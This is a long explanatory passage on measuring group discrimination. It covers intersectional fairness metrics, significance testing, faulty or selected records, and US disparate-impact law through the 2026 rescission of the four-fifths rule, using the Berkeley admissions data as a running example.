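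A well-known test of models by the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues weights each group's gap from the overall figure by the group's share of the data, because estimates for small groups are unreliable. A model passes if no weighted gap exceeds a tolerance. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the data can never make a model fail, because its unweighted gap can't be larger than 1.

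The weights also discourage people from collecting more data on small groups. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall and 15% of the time for one group, a gap of 0.7. If that group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the model passes. If somebody collects more records until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the same model fails. (Himmelreich and colleagues print 0.014, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The arithmetic is the same for admission rates.

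The choice of score can change which model appears fairest. Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on the Adult census data and compared their true positive rates across ten subgroups. Each model was the fairest under at least one way of combining the gaps. One was the fairest by the largest pairwise gap but the most biased by the share of pairs whose gap exceeded a threshold. The researchers also ranked 1,000 random sets of rates by several scores. The rankings were fairly similar with four subgroups (correlations of 0.73 to 0.87) but less so with eight (0.49 to 0.79).

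They advise choosing the score based on which pattern would be most troubling. For incomes in Adult, where the worry is widespread inequality, they suggest the sum of all pairwise gaps. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States, they suggest the share of pairs with a large gap. For most readers, the best main figure to report is probably the largest gap, with the names of the two groups, provided the rate and size of every group appear below it.

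### Separate or crossed attributes

Suppose a table records both age and sex. The analyst can score each attribute on its own and keep the worse result, or cross the attributes into subgroups such as older women and compare those. Duong and Conrad write the two scores, with the maximum as the way of combining gaps, as

separate = max over attributes k of [ highest P(Y = 1 | Z_k = i) − lowest P(Y = 1 | Z_k = j) ]

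crossed = highest P(Y = 1 | Z₁ = i₁, …, Z_p = i_p) − lowest P(Y = 1 | Z₁ = j₁, …, Z_p = j_p)

Here Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, Z₁ to Z_p are the protected attributes, and i and j are the groups or subgroups being compared. The crossed score uses only subgroups that occur in the table, since an empty subgroup has no rate.

Their example has four people, one for each combination of age and sex:

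| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Favourable outcome | Unfavourable outcome |
| Young | Unfavourable outcome | Favourable outcome |

Half of the old, half of the young, half of the men and half of the women succeeded, so the separate score is max(0, 0) = 0. But every old man succeeded and no old woman did, so the crossed score is 1, the highest possible.

The separate score never exceeds the crossed one. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for older and younger women, so it lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates, and the same is true of every other group. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) establishes a similar result for ratios. If the ratio of any two crossed subgroups' rates lies between e^−ε and e^ε, then the ratio of any two groups' rates for each attribute alone lies in the same range. For Berkeley's men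 and women, the smallest ε that works is −ln 0.68, or 0.38.

### How fast subgroups multiply

Crossing attributes catches more, but it divides the same people into more and smaller subgroups. Duong and Conrad scored three datasets both ways:

| Dataset | Attributes | Possible subgroups | Separate score | Crossed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race (5 values), sex (2) | 10 | 20% | 31% |
| Bank Marketing | Job (12), marital status (4) | 48 | 24% | 33% |
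| COMPAS | Race (6), sex (2), age band (3) | 36 | 30% | 100% |

They calculated the scores on the 80% of each dataset set aside for training models. For COMPAS, where the outcome is rearrest within two years, that part contained 34 of the 36 possible subgroups. A crossed score of 100% means that everybody in one subgroup was rearrested and nobody in another was. This is unlikely for two sizeable groups, so at least one was probably tiny. A maximum over small subgroups also tends to be too high even when nobody discriminates.

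Real audits can involve far more subgroups. Himmelreich and colleagues count three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, a plausible set for Europe. These combine into 2,592 subgroups, not counting age. The 4,526 applicants to the six Berkeley departments would average fewer than two per subgroup.

Controlling for legitimate factors makes the subgroups even smaller, because the analyst has to split every stratum. If the Berkeley table also recorded race in Adult's five categories, each department would have ten subgroups. Department B's 25 women would average five per subgroup, and one decision would change the admission rate of a subgroup that size by 20 percentage points.

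One response is to merge categories until the subgroups are large enough, but this risks combining people who were treated differently. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead compares each subgroup with the rest of the population and counts only the part of the gap that exceeds sampling noise. This prevents false alarms like the COMPAS score. But it can't detect discrimination against a subgroup of five people, however badly they fared, because the noise for so few people is larger than almost any gap.

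### What a crossed score can't tell apart

A crossed score can be higher than the separate one even when combining two attributes has no effect beyond the effects of each one. In both rows below, the four subgroups are equally large.

| | Young men | Young women | Older men | Older women | Separate | Crossed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disadvantages that add up | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 20 points | 0 |
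| A disadvantage only for older women | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 10 | 20 | −20 points |

In the first row, being a woman lowers the result by 10 points and being older lowers it by another 10, so older women are 20 points behind young men. In the second row, neither attribute lowers the result on its own, but the combination does. The separate and crossed scores are the same in both rows.

The last column is a quantity defined by Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. For age and sex it is

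interaction = P(older women) − P(older men) − P(young women) + P(young men)

where P is the favourable rate. It is zero when the disadvantages simply add up. In the four-person table it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the most extreme value possible.

Kanubala and Valera tested crossed measures on invented loan decisions for 10,000 people. In some versions of the data, race and gender each lowered the chance of a loan independently, and in others only their combination mattered. Four measures that work on recorded decisions stayed near zero when there was no bias and rose as either kind of bias grew stronger, so a high score doesn't show which kind is present. They scored the independent disadvantages higher than the combined one, but that ranking partly reflects the strengths Kanubala and Valera gave each bias.

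An analyst needs all four rates to calculate the interaction. As an example of intersectional discrimination, Kanubala and Valera cite a study of job applications in which women with Turkish names got fewer interview invitations than women with German-sounding names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. The fourth rate would come from applicants with German names and headscarves.

### Mutual information over all subgroups

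Mutual information measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another, and the analyst doesn't have to choose which pairs of groups to compare. The analyst treats each combination of protected attributes as one value and sums over all the combinations. Mutual information is zero only if every subgroup has the same distribution of outcomes, and the formula also works for outcomes with more than two values. In the four-person table, it is 0 for age alone, 0 for sex alone and 1 bit for the two together.

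*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) builds a general method on this idea. It defines a "benefit" for each person that depends on the fairness goal, and measures the mutual information between that benefit and the full set of protected attributes. For statistical parity, the benefit is the model's prediction, or it can be the recorded outcome when there is only a dataset. For equal accuracy, it is whether the prediction was right. The method adds the mutual information to a model's training objective as a penalty.

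On the Adult dataset, they combined race, sex and relationship status, each with two values, into eight subgroups. As the penalty grew, the gap between any two subgroups in the share predicted to have a high income fell to 20 points or less. Berkeley's 14.2-point gap would also meet this generous limit. The method was less effective at equalising true positive rates, especially for the non-white subgroups, because fewer people in the data have high incomes. They also divided photographs of celebrities into four subgroups and predicted hair colour from three options. The strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96%, and accuracy fell by at most 9.1%.

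The drawback is that the score is hard to interpret. Before any correction, the Adult model's mutual information for statistical parity was 0.0037, which looks negligible, yet at least one pair of subgroups was more than 20 points apart. For the imaginary groups A to F, with rates from 6% to 64%, the mutual information is 0.14 bits. Monnier and colleagues compare raw scores across fairness goals, but they warn in a footnote that such scores are not in general on the same scale. Dividing by the entropy of the benefit helps with the scale but doesn't make the score easier to interpret.

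Mutual information and a sum of gaps can also rank methods differently. In a comparison on Adult, at the strongest setting reported, a newly proposed method had lower mutual information than an older one (0.0045 against 0.0054) but a higher sum of gaps from the overall rate (0.19 against 0.08). Mutual information also weights each subgroup by its size, so a badly treated small subgroup barely changes the result. It works well as a penalty in training or as a quick check for any dependence, but poorly as the figure to publish.

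### When to cross attributes

Duong and Conrad recommend the crossed score if every subgroup is large enough for statistically significant conclusions, and the separate score otherwise. This is a sensible starting point, but the large subgroups are still usable when others are small. A slightly longer rule starts by counting the people in each subgroup. A minimum of 100 people per subgroup is a rough guide, since at that size one decision changes the subgroup's rate by one percentage point.

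- **Cross the attributes** if every subgroup has at least 100 people. If the crossed gap is small enough to accept, the analyst can stop there, because no separate gap can be larger.
- **Report both** if the crossed gap is too large to accept. Add the interaction, or the full list of subgroup rates if there are more than two attributes, so that readers can see whether the disadvantages add up or arise only in combination.
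- **Keep the attributes apart** if most subgroups fall below the minimum. A separate score of 0 is then weak reassurance, as the four-person table shows, and the analyst should say that nobody has checked the combinations.

If only a few subgroups are too small, the analyst can publish the separate scores and the crossed gap among the remaining subgroups, and list the excluded subgroups with their sizes. For COMPAS, the analyst would report the 30%, the crossed gap without the tiny subgroups, and those subgroups' names and sizes, instead of only the 100%.

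## Telling a real gap from chance and bad records

The 100% score for COMPAS probably came from a subgroup with very few members, where chance alone can produce an extreme rate. Significance tests and confidence intervals show how large a gap chance could plausibly produce. They don't detect wrong or incomplete records, which need separate checks.

### What chance means in a complete table

The Berkeley table covers every applicant to the six departments, so the gap can't come from an unlucky sample. But chance still affected the admission decisions. Factors unrelated to sex, such as who read a file or who else applied that year, could have happened to favour men a little.

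The p-value of the gap is the probability that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if men and women had the same chance of admission. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

### A test and two intervals

The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, which is the amount the difference typically varies by luck:

SE = √[ p_a(1 − p_a) / n_a + p_d(1 − p_d) / n_d ]

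For Berkeley the standard error is √[0.445 × 0.555 / 2,691 + 0.304 × 0.696 / 1,835] = 0.0144. The gap of 0.142 is 9.8 standard errors from zero, far beyond the 1.96 that corresponds to a p-value of 5%. Many textbooks use the overall rate, 0.388, in both terms, because the test assumes that both groups have equal chances. This gives 9.6 standard errors. Either way, the p-value is less than one in a billion billion.

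The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference about 95% of the time:

difference ± 1.96 × SE = 14.2 ± 2.8 points

The interval runs from 11.3 to 17.0 points.

Ratios vary less symmetrically than differences, so analysts often calculate the interval on the logarithm and convert back. With s_a and s_d as the numbers of people who received the favourable outcome,

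SE of ln(ratio) = √[ 1/s_d − 1/n_d + 1/s_a − 1/n_a ]

For Berkeley this is 0.041, and the impact ratio of 0.68 has an interval from 0.63 to 0.74.

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) warns against the common shortcut of calculating an interval for each group's rate and checking whether the two overlap. In its example, a policy affects 60% of 200 people in one group and 48% of 257 in another. The first interval starts at 53.2% and the second ends at 54.1%, so they overlap. But the interval for the difference between the two rates starts at 2.9 points, so it excludes zero.

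### Small counts and many groups

Suppose a firm hires 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. Its impact ratio is 0.60, worse than Berkeley's, but the 20-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. The interval for the difference runs from women 16 points ahead to men 56 points ahead. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.70. Calculated without the logarithm, the ratio's interval would start at −0.03, but a ratio of hiring rates can't be negative. The fair housing article recommends the logarithm for samples of up to about 50 and the plain ratio for larger ones.

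These formulas are approximations, and they are unreliable when a count is as low as three. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. Of all the ways to give 13 jobs to 30 people, 26% leave the women with three jobs or fewer. Adding the outcomes that favour the women and are at least as unlikely as the actual one gives a two-sided p-value of 44%.

An exact p-value cannot make up for too little data. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests on small samples and found significance testing of limited value because it often misses real gaps.

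For several groups at once, the chi-square test adds up how far each group's rate r_i is from the overall rate p:

χ² = Σ n_i (r_i − p)² / [ p(1 − p) ]

If departments A to F were six ethnic groups, the chi-squared statistic would be 779. For six groups, any value above 11.1 is significant at the 5% level. A significant result means that at least one group differs, but the test doesn't show which one.

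### The Berkeley departments again

Women lead in four of the six departments, but testing each department separately changes how to interpret those leads. The last column gives the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time, roughly 2.8 standard errors.

| Department | Men's rate minus women's | 95% interval | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20.3 points | −28.3 to −12.4 | 14 points |
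| B | −5.0 | −23.7 to +13.8 | 28 |
| C | +2.9 | −3.6 to +9.3 | 9 |
| D | −1.8 | −8.4 to +4.8 | 9 |
| E | +3.8 | −3.8 to +11.5 | 11 |
| F | −1.1 | −4.8 to +2.5 | 5 |

Only Department A's gap is distinguishable from zero. Department B had 25 female applicants, so even a 20-point gap in favour of either sex might not show up reliably in these numbers. The unexplained difference, which allows for department, is −3.6 points. If the shares of applicants in each department are treated as fixed, its interval runs from −7.0 to −0.2, which barely excludes zero.

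### Two opposite errors

Suppose a lender approves 50.3% of a million men and 50.0% of a million women. The gap is 4.2 standard errors from zero, so it is highly statistically significant even though the impact ratio, 0.994, is close to 1. The small firm has an impact ratio of 0.60, but its gap is not statistically significant. An analyst who looked only at significance would investigate the lender and ignore the firm.

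A fixed threshold for the size of a gap can flag gaps that may be due to chance and miss real ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared a 10-point threshold with significance tests on the predictions of models trained on Adult and COMPAS, using 20 random splits of each dataset. The threshold flagged some small subgroups whose interval estimates of the gap included zero, but not a large Adult subgroup whose smaller gap was clearly not due to chance. It flagged one small COMPAS subgroup in about half of the splits, while the test gave the same result for that subgroup in every split.

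A report needs both the size of the gap and its confidence interval. Žliobaitė notes that a test that finds nothing does not prove there is no discrimination, since the dataset may be too small. Her claim that a significant result means discrimination is present is too strong, because Berkeley's overall admissions gap is highly significant and applicants' choice of department accounts for all of it.

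*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* recommends starting from measures of effect size in large employment cases, such as the percentage of variance explained. But that percentage can make a substantial gap look negligible. Sex explains only 2% of the variance in Berkeley admissions, even though the gap is equivalent to 260 places.

The 5% convention is also a choice about which error is worse, a false accusation or missed discrimination. The fair housing article argues that weighing the harms of each would usually lead to a different level.

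### How small is too small

Ferrara and colleagues use the ordinary interval when all four counts (favourable and unfavourable, inside and outside the group) are at least 30. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian calculation:

1. Treat every possible set of shares for the four counts as equally plausible before seeing the data.
2. Update those plausibilities with the actual counts.
3. Draw many random sets of shares from the result and calculate the difference in each.
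4. Report the middle 95% of the differences.

For the small firm, this gives an average gap of 17 points instead of 20, and an interval from about 17 points in women's favour to 48 in men's. The starting assumption pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when there are fewer people.

They also calculated how badly a group must fare before a test can detect a disadvantage. If half of the whole population is refused, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals. If 90% are refused, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. At that refusal rate, a smaller group can't produce significant evidence of disadvantage, whatever the decision-maker did.

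### The largest gap among many subgroups

Suppose 5,000 people each have an 80% chance of getting a loan, and an analyst sorts them into groups of equal size that have nothing to do with the decision. The largest gap between any two groups will almost always be above zero, because it compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. The figures below are approximate averages.

| Number of groups | People in each | Largest gap from luck alone |
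|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 1 point |
| 10 | 500 | 6 points |
| 50 | 100 | 18 points |
| 100 | 50 | 28 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways of summarising gaps across groups, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 groups with known true rates. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups got smaller. An analyst comparing 15 age groups with 40 languages could therefore conclude that the gaps between language groups are larger, even if the true gaps were the same.

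For the variance, they could calculate the error exactly:

expected variance of observed rates = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction is to subtract the second term, an idea that goes back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954. It gives the right answer on average, but an interval around it needs a further correction. Analysts often make intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original records, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time. Every draw adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a larger term, the average over groups of

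2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n²

where r is the group's rate in the new draw and n is its size.

The intervals for the variance were checked on 100 simulated groups, 1,000 times for each set-up. A 95% interval should contain the true variance 95% of the time.

| True rates | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| Spread from 10% to 90% | 10–15% | 60–68% | 93–95% |

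On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals for variation in a model's true positive rate by race and by age excluded zero, so the model looked uneven on both attributes. The doubly corrected intervals included zero.

The correction applies to the variance, which is harder to explain than the largest gap. To test the largest gap instead, an analyst can shuffle the outcomes among all the people at random a thousand times and find the largest gap each time. With 100 groups like those in the example, the shuffled gaps would average about 28 points, so an observed gap of 30 would be little evidence of a real difference.

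Testing many subgroups one by one also produces false alarms. If nobody discriminated, testing 36 subgroups at the 5% level would still produce about two. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. The fair housing article applied it to three comparisons of an apartment complex's occupancy limits with government guidelines. One comparison had a p-value of 2.6%, which is significant on its own but not at the corrected level of 1.7%. Because the correction makes real discrimination harder to detect, the article favors a less strict method that limits the share of alarms that are false.

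Newer tools include uncertainty in the measurement. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for checking models, gives an interval for every subgroup's result and lets the user set a minimum group size. It ranks subgroups by both the size of the gap and its p-value to select which ones to display. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* scores a gap by the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval, or as zero if the interval includes zero. For men and women at Berkeley, the score would be 11.3 points overall, 12.4 in Department A and zero in every other department. But the score depends on the amount of data, so it is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. The small firm scores zero, while a firm with the same hiring rates and ten times as many applicants would score 8.7.

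### Outcomes that contain prejudice

More data narrows a confidence interval but doesn't correct errors in the records. With ten times as many applicants, the interval for Berkeley's overall gap would be under two percentage points wide, but it would be just as misleading if the records were faulty.

An outcome in the data can reflect the prejudice of whoever recorded it. Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each do good work. Supervisors give a good rating to all 50 of those men but only 30 of those women, and the firm promotes everyone with a good rating.

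The effect depends on how the analyst uses the ratings. If they are the outcome, men lead by 20 points although the work is equally good. If the analyst treats them as a legitimate factor for explaining promotions, men and women with the same rating have the same chance of promotion, so the unexplained difference is zero and the measure doesn't show the prejudice in the ratings.

The best sign of biased ratings is that men and women with the same rating differ in how well they actually work. Here 20 of the 70 women with poor ratings do good work, but none of the 50 men with poor ratings do. The ratings are also suspect if the gap shrinks on an outcome that needs less judgement, such as sales or anonymously marked exams, or if the gap varies widely between supervisors with similar teams.

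### Outcomes known only for selected people

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group are strong applicants, who repay 95% of the time, while the rest repay 60% of the time. The bank lends to all the men but only to the strong women. In its records, 77.5% of men and 95% of women repaid. The two groups of applicants are identical, but the women look like much better borrowers because the bank turned away the 500 weaker women and lent to the equivalent men.

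A group held to a higher standard than another looks better in the recorded outcomes. The sign of this is that outcomes are missing more often in one group. In this case, they are missing for half of the women and none of the men, but an analyst won't see this if someone has already deleted the incomplete rows.

The analyst can still calculate limits on the women's repayment rate. It would be 47.5% if none of the rejected women would have repaid, and 97.5% if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires new information, such as the rejected applicants' repayments to other lenders, or repayments on a small number of loans to people the bank would normally turn down.

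### People who never applied

People who don't apply because they expect rejection are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of their group's rate. When the weaker candidates stay away, the group's rate rises and the gap shrinks or reverses. Suppose 100 more women would have applied to Berkeley's Department A if nobody had discouraged them, and the department would have admitted 40. The women's rate would have been 129 out of 208, or 62.0%, against 62.1% for men, and the only significant departmental gap in the table would have disappeared. Deterrence can also widen a gap if the strongest candidates go elsewhere.

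An analyst can look for it by comparing the applicants with the people who could have applied. A department where women are 12% of applicants but 30% of graduates in the subject needs an explanation. Applications that never reached a decision are another clue. Berkeley received about 15,000 applications in 1973 but had only 12,763 to decide on. The others included applications that applicants had withdrawn, moved to a different term or left incomplete. These missing applications could matter if women withdrew or abandoned theirs more often than men.

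Sometimes it is better not to use data on applicants. Some US landlords refuse housing vouchers, which help people on low incomes pay rent, so voucher holders have little reason to apply to them. The fair housing article instead uses a survey of households in Washington, D.C., to compare the shares of Black and white households with incomes low enough for a voucher. Each surveyed household represents a different number of households, and weighting them accordingly lowered every ratio between the shares.

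### Guessing a missing protected attribute

Organisations often have no record of ethnic origin, and the law sometimes restricts collecting it. Analysts may then guess it from names or postcodes, and some guesses will be wrong. The wrong guesses can make the measured gap too large or too small, depending on whether they are related to the outcome.

If they are unrelated, the gap shrinks. Let e be the share of wrong guesses in one guessed group and f the share in the other:

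measured gap = (1 − e − f) × true gap

If Berkeley had lost its record of applicants' sex and guessed it from first names, and 10% of the people in each guessed group were misclassified, the 14.2-point gap would appear as 11.3 points.

Guessing race from postcodes can instead make a gap look larger than it is. Suppose a city has equal numbers of white and non-white loan applicants, and 80% of each group live in their own group's neighbourhood. A bank approves 60% of applicants from the mostly white neighbourhood and 30% from the other, whatever their race. The true approval rates are 54% for white applicants and 36% for non-white applicants, a gap of 18 points. An analyst who guesses race from the neighbourhood would measure rates of 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points. If the analyst guessed from names instead, and 20% of the guesses in each group were wrong for reasons unrelated to the bank's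 decisions, the measured gap would be 10.8 points.

To check this, the analyst can ask a sample of people for their actual group and compare their answers with the guesses, separately for those who got the favourable outcome and those who didn't. If the error rates differ between the two outcomes, the formula above does not apply. Another warning sign is a gap that changes a lot when the analyst discards the less certain guesses.

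Analysts can also put people whose group is not recorded in a separate category. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of early warning systems, does this for unknown gender. The category has only 42 people in the test data, and the paper identifies it as the group for which uncertainty matters most. A separate category avoids wrong guesses about group membership, but the measured gap between the known groups can still mislead if people who leave the question blank fare differently from those who answer it.

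## What the law counts as evidence of discrimination

A gap that is too large to be explained by chance and is based on reliable records can still be lawful, because a decision-maker can usually justify it. Courts in the United States and the European Union therefore treat a statistic as initial evidence in a case. They have never agreed on how large the gap must be, and in 2026 the main US agency for job discrimination voted to abandon the best-known threshold, the four-fifths rule's 80%.

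### The ratio and the doctrine

Much fairness software reports the impact ratio, which is 0.68 for the six Berkeley departments, under the label "disparate impact". In US law, disparate impact is a kind of liability. An employer can break the law unintentionally by using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others and lacks an adequate business reason.

The doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power, decided by the Supreme Court in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because both requirements fell harder on Black applicants and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers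 employment. A claim has three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

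Discrimination measures are most useful in step 1. They also help in step 3, which requires comparing the gap under the current practice with the gap under the alternative. Step 2 needs different evidence, such as a study of whether people with higher test scores do the job better.

The word "particular" in step 1 affects which gap to measure. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), the line workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly non-white, while the better jobs off the line went mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough to show discrimination and that the workers had to identify the hiring practice that produced it.

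The same rule can help a claimant. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that the higher overall promotion rate for Black candidates did not excuse the test, because the test had denied promotion to individual people who failed it.

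Title VII does not cover university admissions, but the Berkeley table illustrates what the rule requires if we treat the university as an employer with six hiring departments. A claimant could not challenge the 14.2-point gap itself, because it is not a practice. They could challenge the decisions of one department, but only C and E admitted women at a lower rate than men, and neither gap is distinguishable from chance. They could also challenge the way the university divided places among departments, which accounts for the whole gap, and the university would then have to justify that division. Title VII allows a court to analyse a decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its parts cannot be separated, but Berkeley's records make the departments easy to separate.

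### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly issued the rule of thumb in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under these guidelines, an enforcement agency would generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

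The same paragraph gave exceptions. A smaller gap could count as evidence of discrimination if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive had changed who applied. The firm that hired 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women, with an impact ratio of 0.60, would probably have fallen under the exception for small numbers.

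Courts have often preferred significance tests. In Castaneda v. Partida (1977), Mexican Americans were 79.1% of a Texas county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Lower courts adopted the phrase in employment cases. Two standard deviations is close to the usual 5% significance threshold.

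The table applies both methods to Berkeley.

| Department | Sex with the lower rate | Impact ratio | Below 0.8 | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 0.75 | Yes | 5.0 |
| B | Men | 0.93 | No | 0.5 |
| C | Women | 0.92 | No | 0.9 |
| D | Men | 0.95 | No | 0.5 |
| E | Women | 0.86 | No | 1.0 |
| F | Men | 0.84 | No | 0.6 |
| All six | Women | 0.68 | Yes | 9.8 |

The two methods agree on every row, and the only department they flag is A, where men had the lower admission rate. They would have disagreed on Department F if it had admitted 21 men instead of 22. The ratio would have fallen just below 0.8, but the gap would still have been well within the range of chance.

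The four-fifths rule and significance tests disagree most when nearly everyone succeeds. In Jones v. City of Boston, Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets and 0.3% of white ones tested positive for cocaine. The impact ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, far above four-fifths, but the gap was statistically significant. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that a significant gap satisfied step 1 and did not also have to be large. Two years later it accepted the test as job related but let the officers argue, under step 3, that the city could have followed up positive results with urine tests.

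With enough officers, almost any gap would be statistically significant, but the gap in Boston also mattered in practice. Black officers were more than four times as likely to test positive, and they could lose their jobs if they did.

### Why 0.8 is not a definition of fairness

Critics say that hiring software vendors who treat 0.8 as a hard limit misread the law, and case law supports the critics. The ratio bears only on the first step, so a practice below 0.8 can be lawful if it is job related, and one above 0.8 can be unlawful if the gap is significant and the employer has no good reason for the practice. An employer who rejects one applicant because of her race has broken the law even if its ratio is 1.

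Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) is the clearest authority. New Haven, Connecticut, held written exams for promotion in its fire department, and Black and Hispanic candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results, and the firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court agreed that the ratios of pass rates were well below 80%, but ruled that the city had intentionally discriminated by throwing out the results. The statistical gap alone was not a strong basis for thinking the city would have lost a disparate-impact case, because the exams could still have been job related.

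A model builder who adjusts decisions until the ratio reaches 0.8 may run the same risk. Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from changing test scores, or using different cut-off scores, by race or sex. Some techniques for "removing disparate impact" make very similar adjustments.

The ratio is a poor target on moral grounds too. At Berkeley, the six departments could have reached a ratio of 0.8 by admitting 97 more women or by turning away 177 of the men they admitted, though turning men away would have helped no women.

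### US federal law in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability wherever the law lets them. The Justice Department has quoted the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It argued that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination.

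The change for employers came on 9 June 2026, with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, part of the Justice Department, advises the executive branch on what the law means. Its opinion concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, by an argument in four parts:

- Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group.
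- An employer who fears liability for the numbers will therefore start making decisions by race to improve them.
- The government may not discriminate by race, and may not push private employers into doing so.
- Title VII must therefore cover only those disparities that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

The office cites Ricci as proof of the pressure, but in that case the Supreme Court did not think the city's statistics forced it to do anything. The office replies in a footnote that the threat of liability distorts decisions even when the employer would have won. That is plausible, and it is a strong argument against treating 0.8 as a quota, but a weaker one against using a ratio to decide which practices need a closer look. An employer whose test fails the screen can look for evidence that the test works without making any decision based on race.

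The opinion makes three "corrections" to the doctrine. An employer needs to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. From the start of the case, the plaintiff has to show that the practice, and no outside factor, caused the disparity. The plaintiff also has to offer evidence of an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

The first correction is hard to reconcile with Griggs. Duke Power lost that case even though it said its requirements would improve the general quality of its workforce, which sounds like a valid business purpose. The last correction also looks stricter than the statute, which requires a plaintiff to identify an alternative only after the employer has shown that its practice is job related.

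Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, defends the older reading. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She thinks this matters more now that software screens applicants, since it can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. It also seems hard to prove that such a rejection was intentional discrimination.

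Other agencies followed the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, announced that it had removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases because it considers them beyond its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The National Law Review described ten changes on the EEOC's agenda for 2026. The first, the withdrawal of 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, took place on 6 July.

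SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 December that the EEOC had approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an unsigned news item, reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December.

The rule withdraws the EEOC's version of guidelines that four agencies adopted. The Labor Department's version, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, applies to federal contractors and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. Title VII has not changed either. Only Congress can repeal its three steps, and workers can still sue under them. The guidelines never bound judges, and in 1988 a Supreme Court plurality called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb. Judges can also reject the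 Office of Legal Counsel's reading, which binds only the executive branch.

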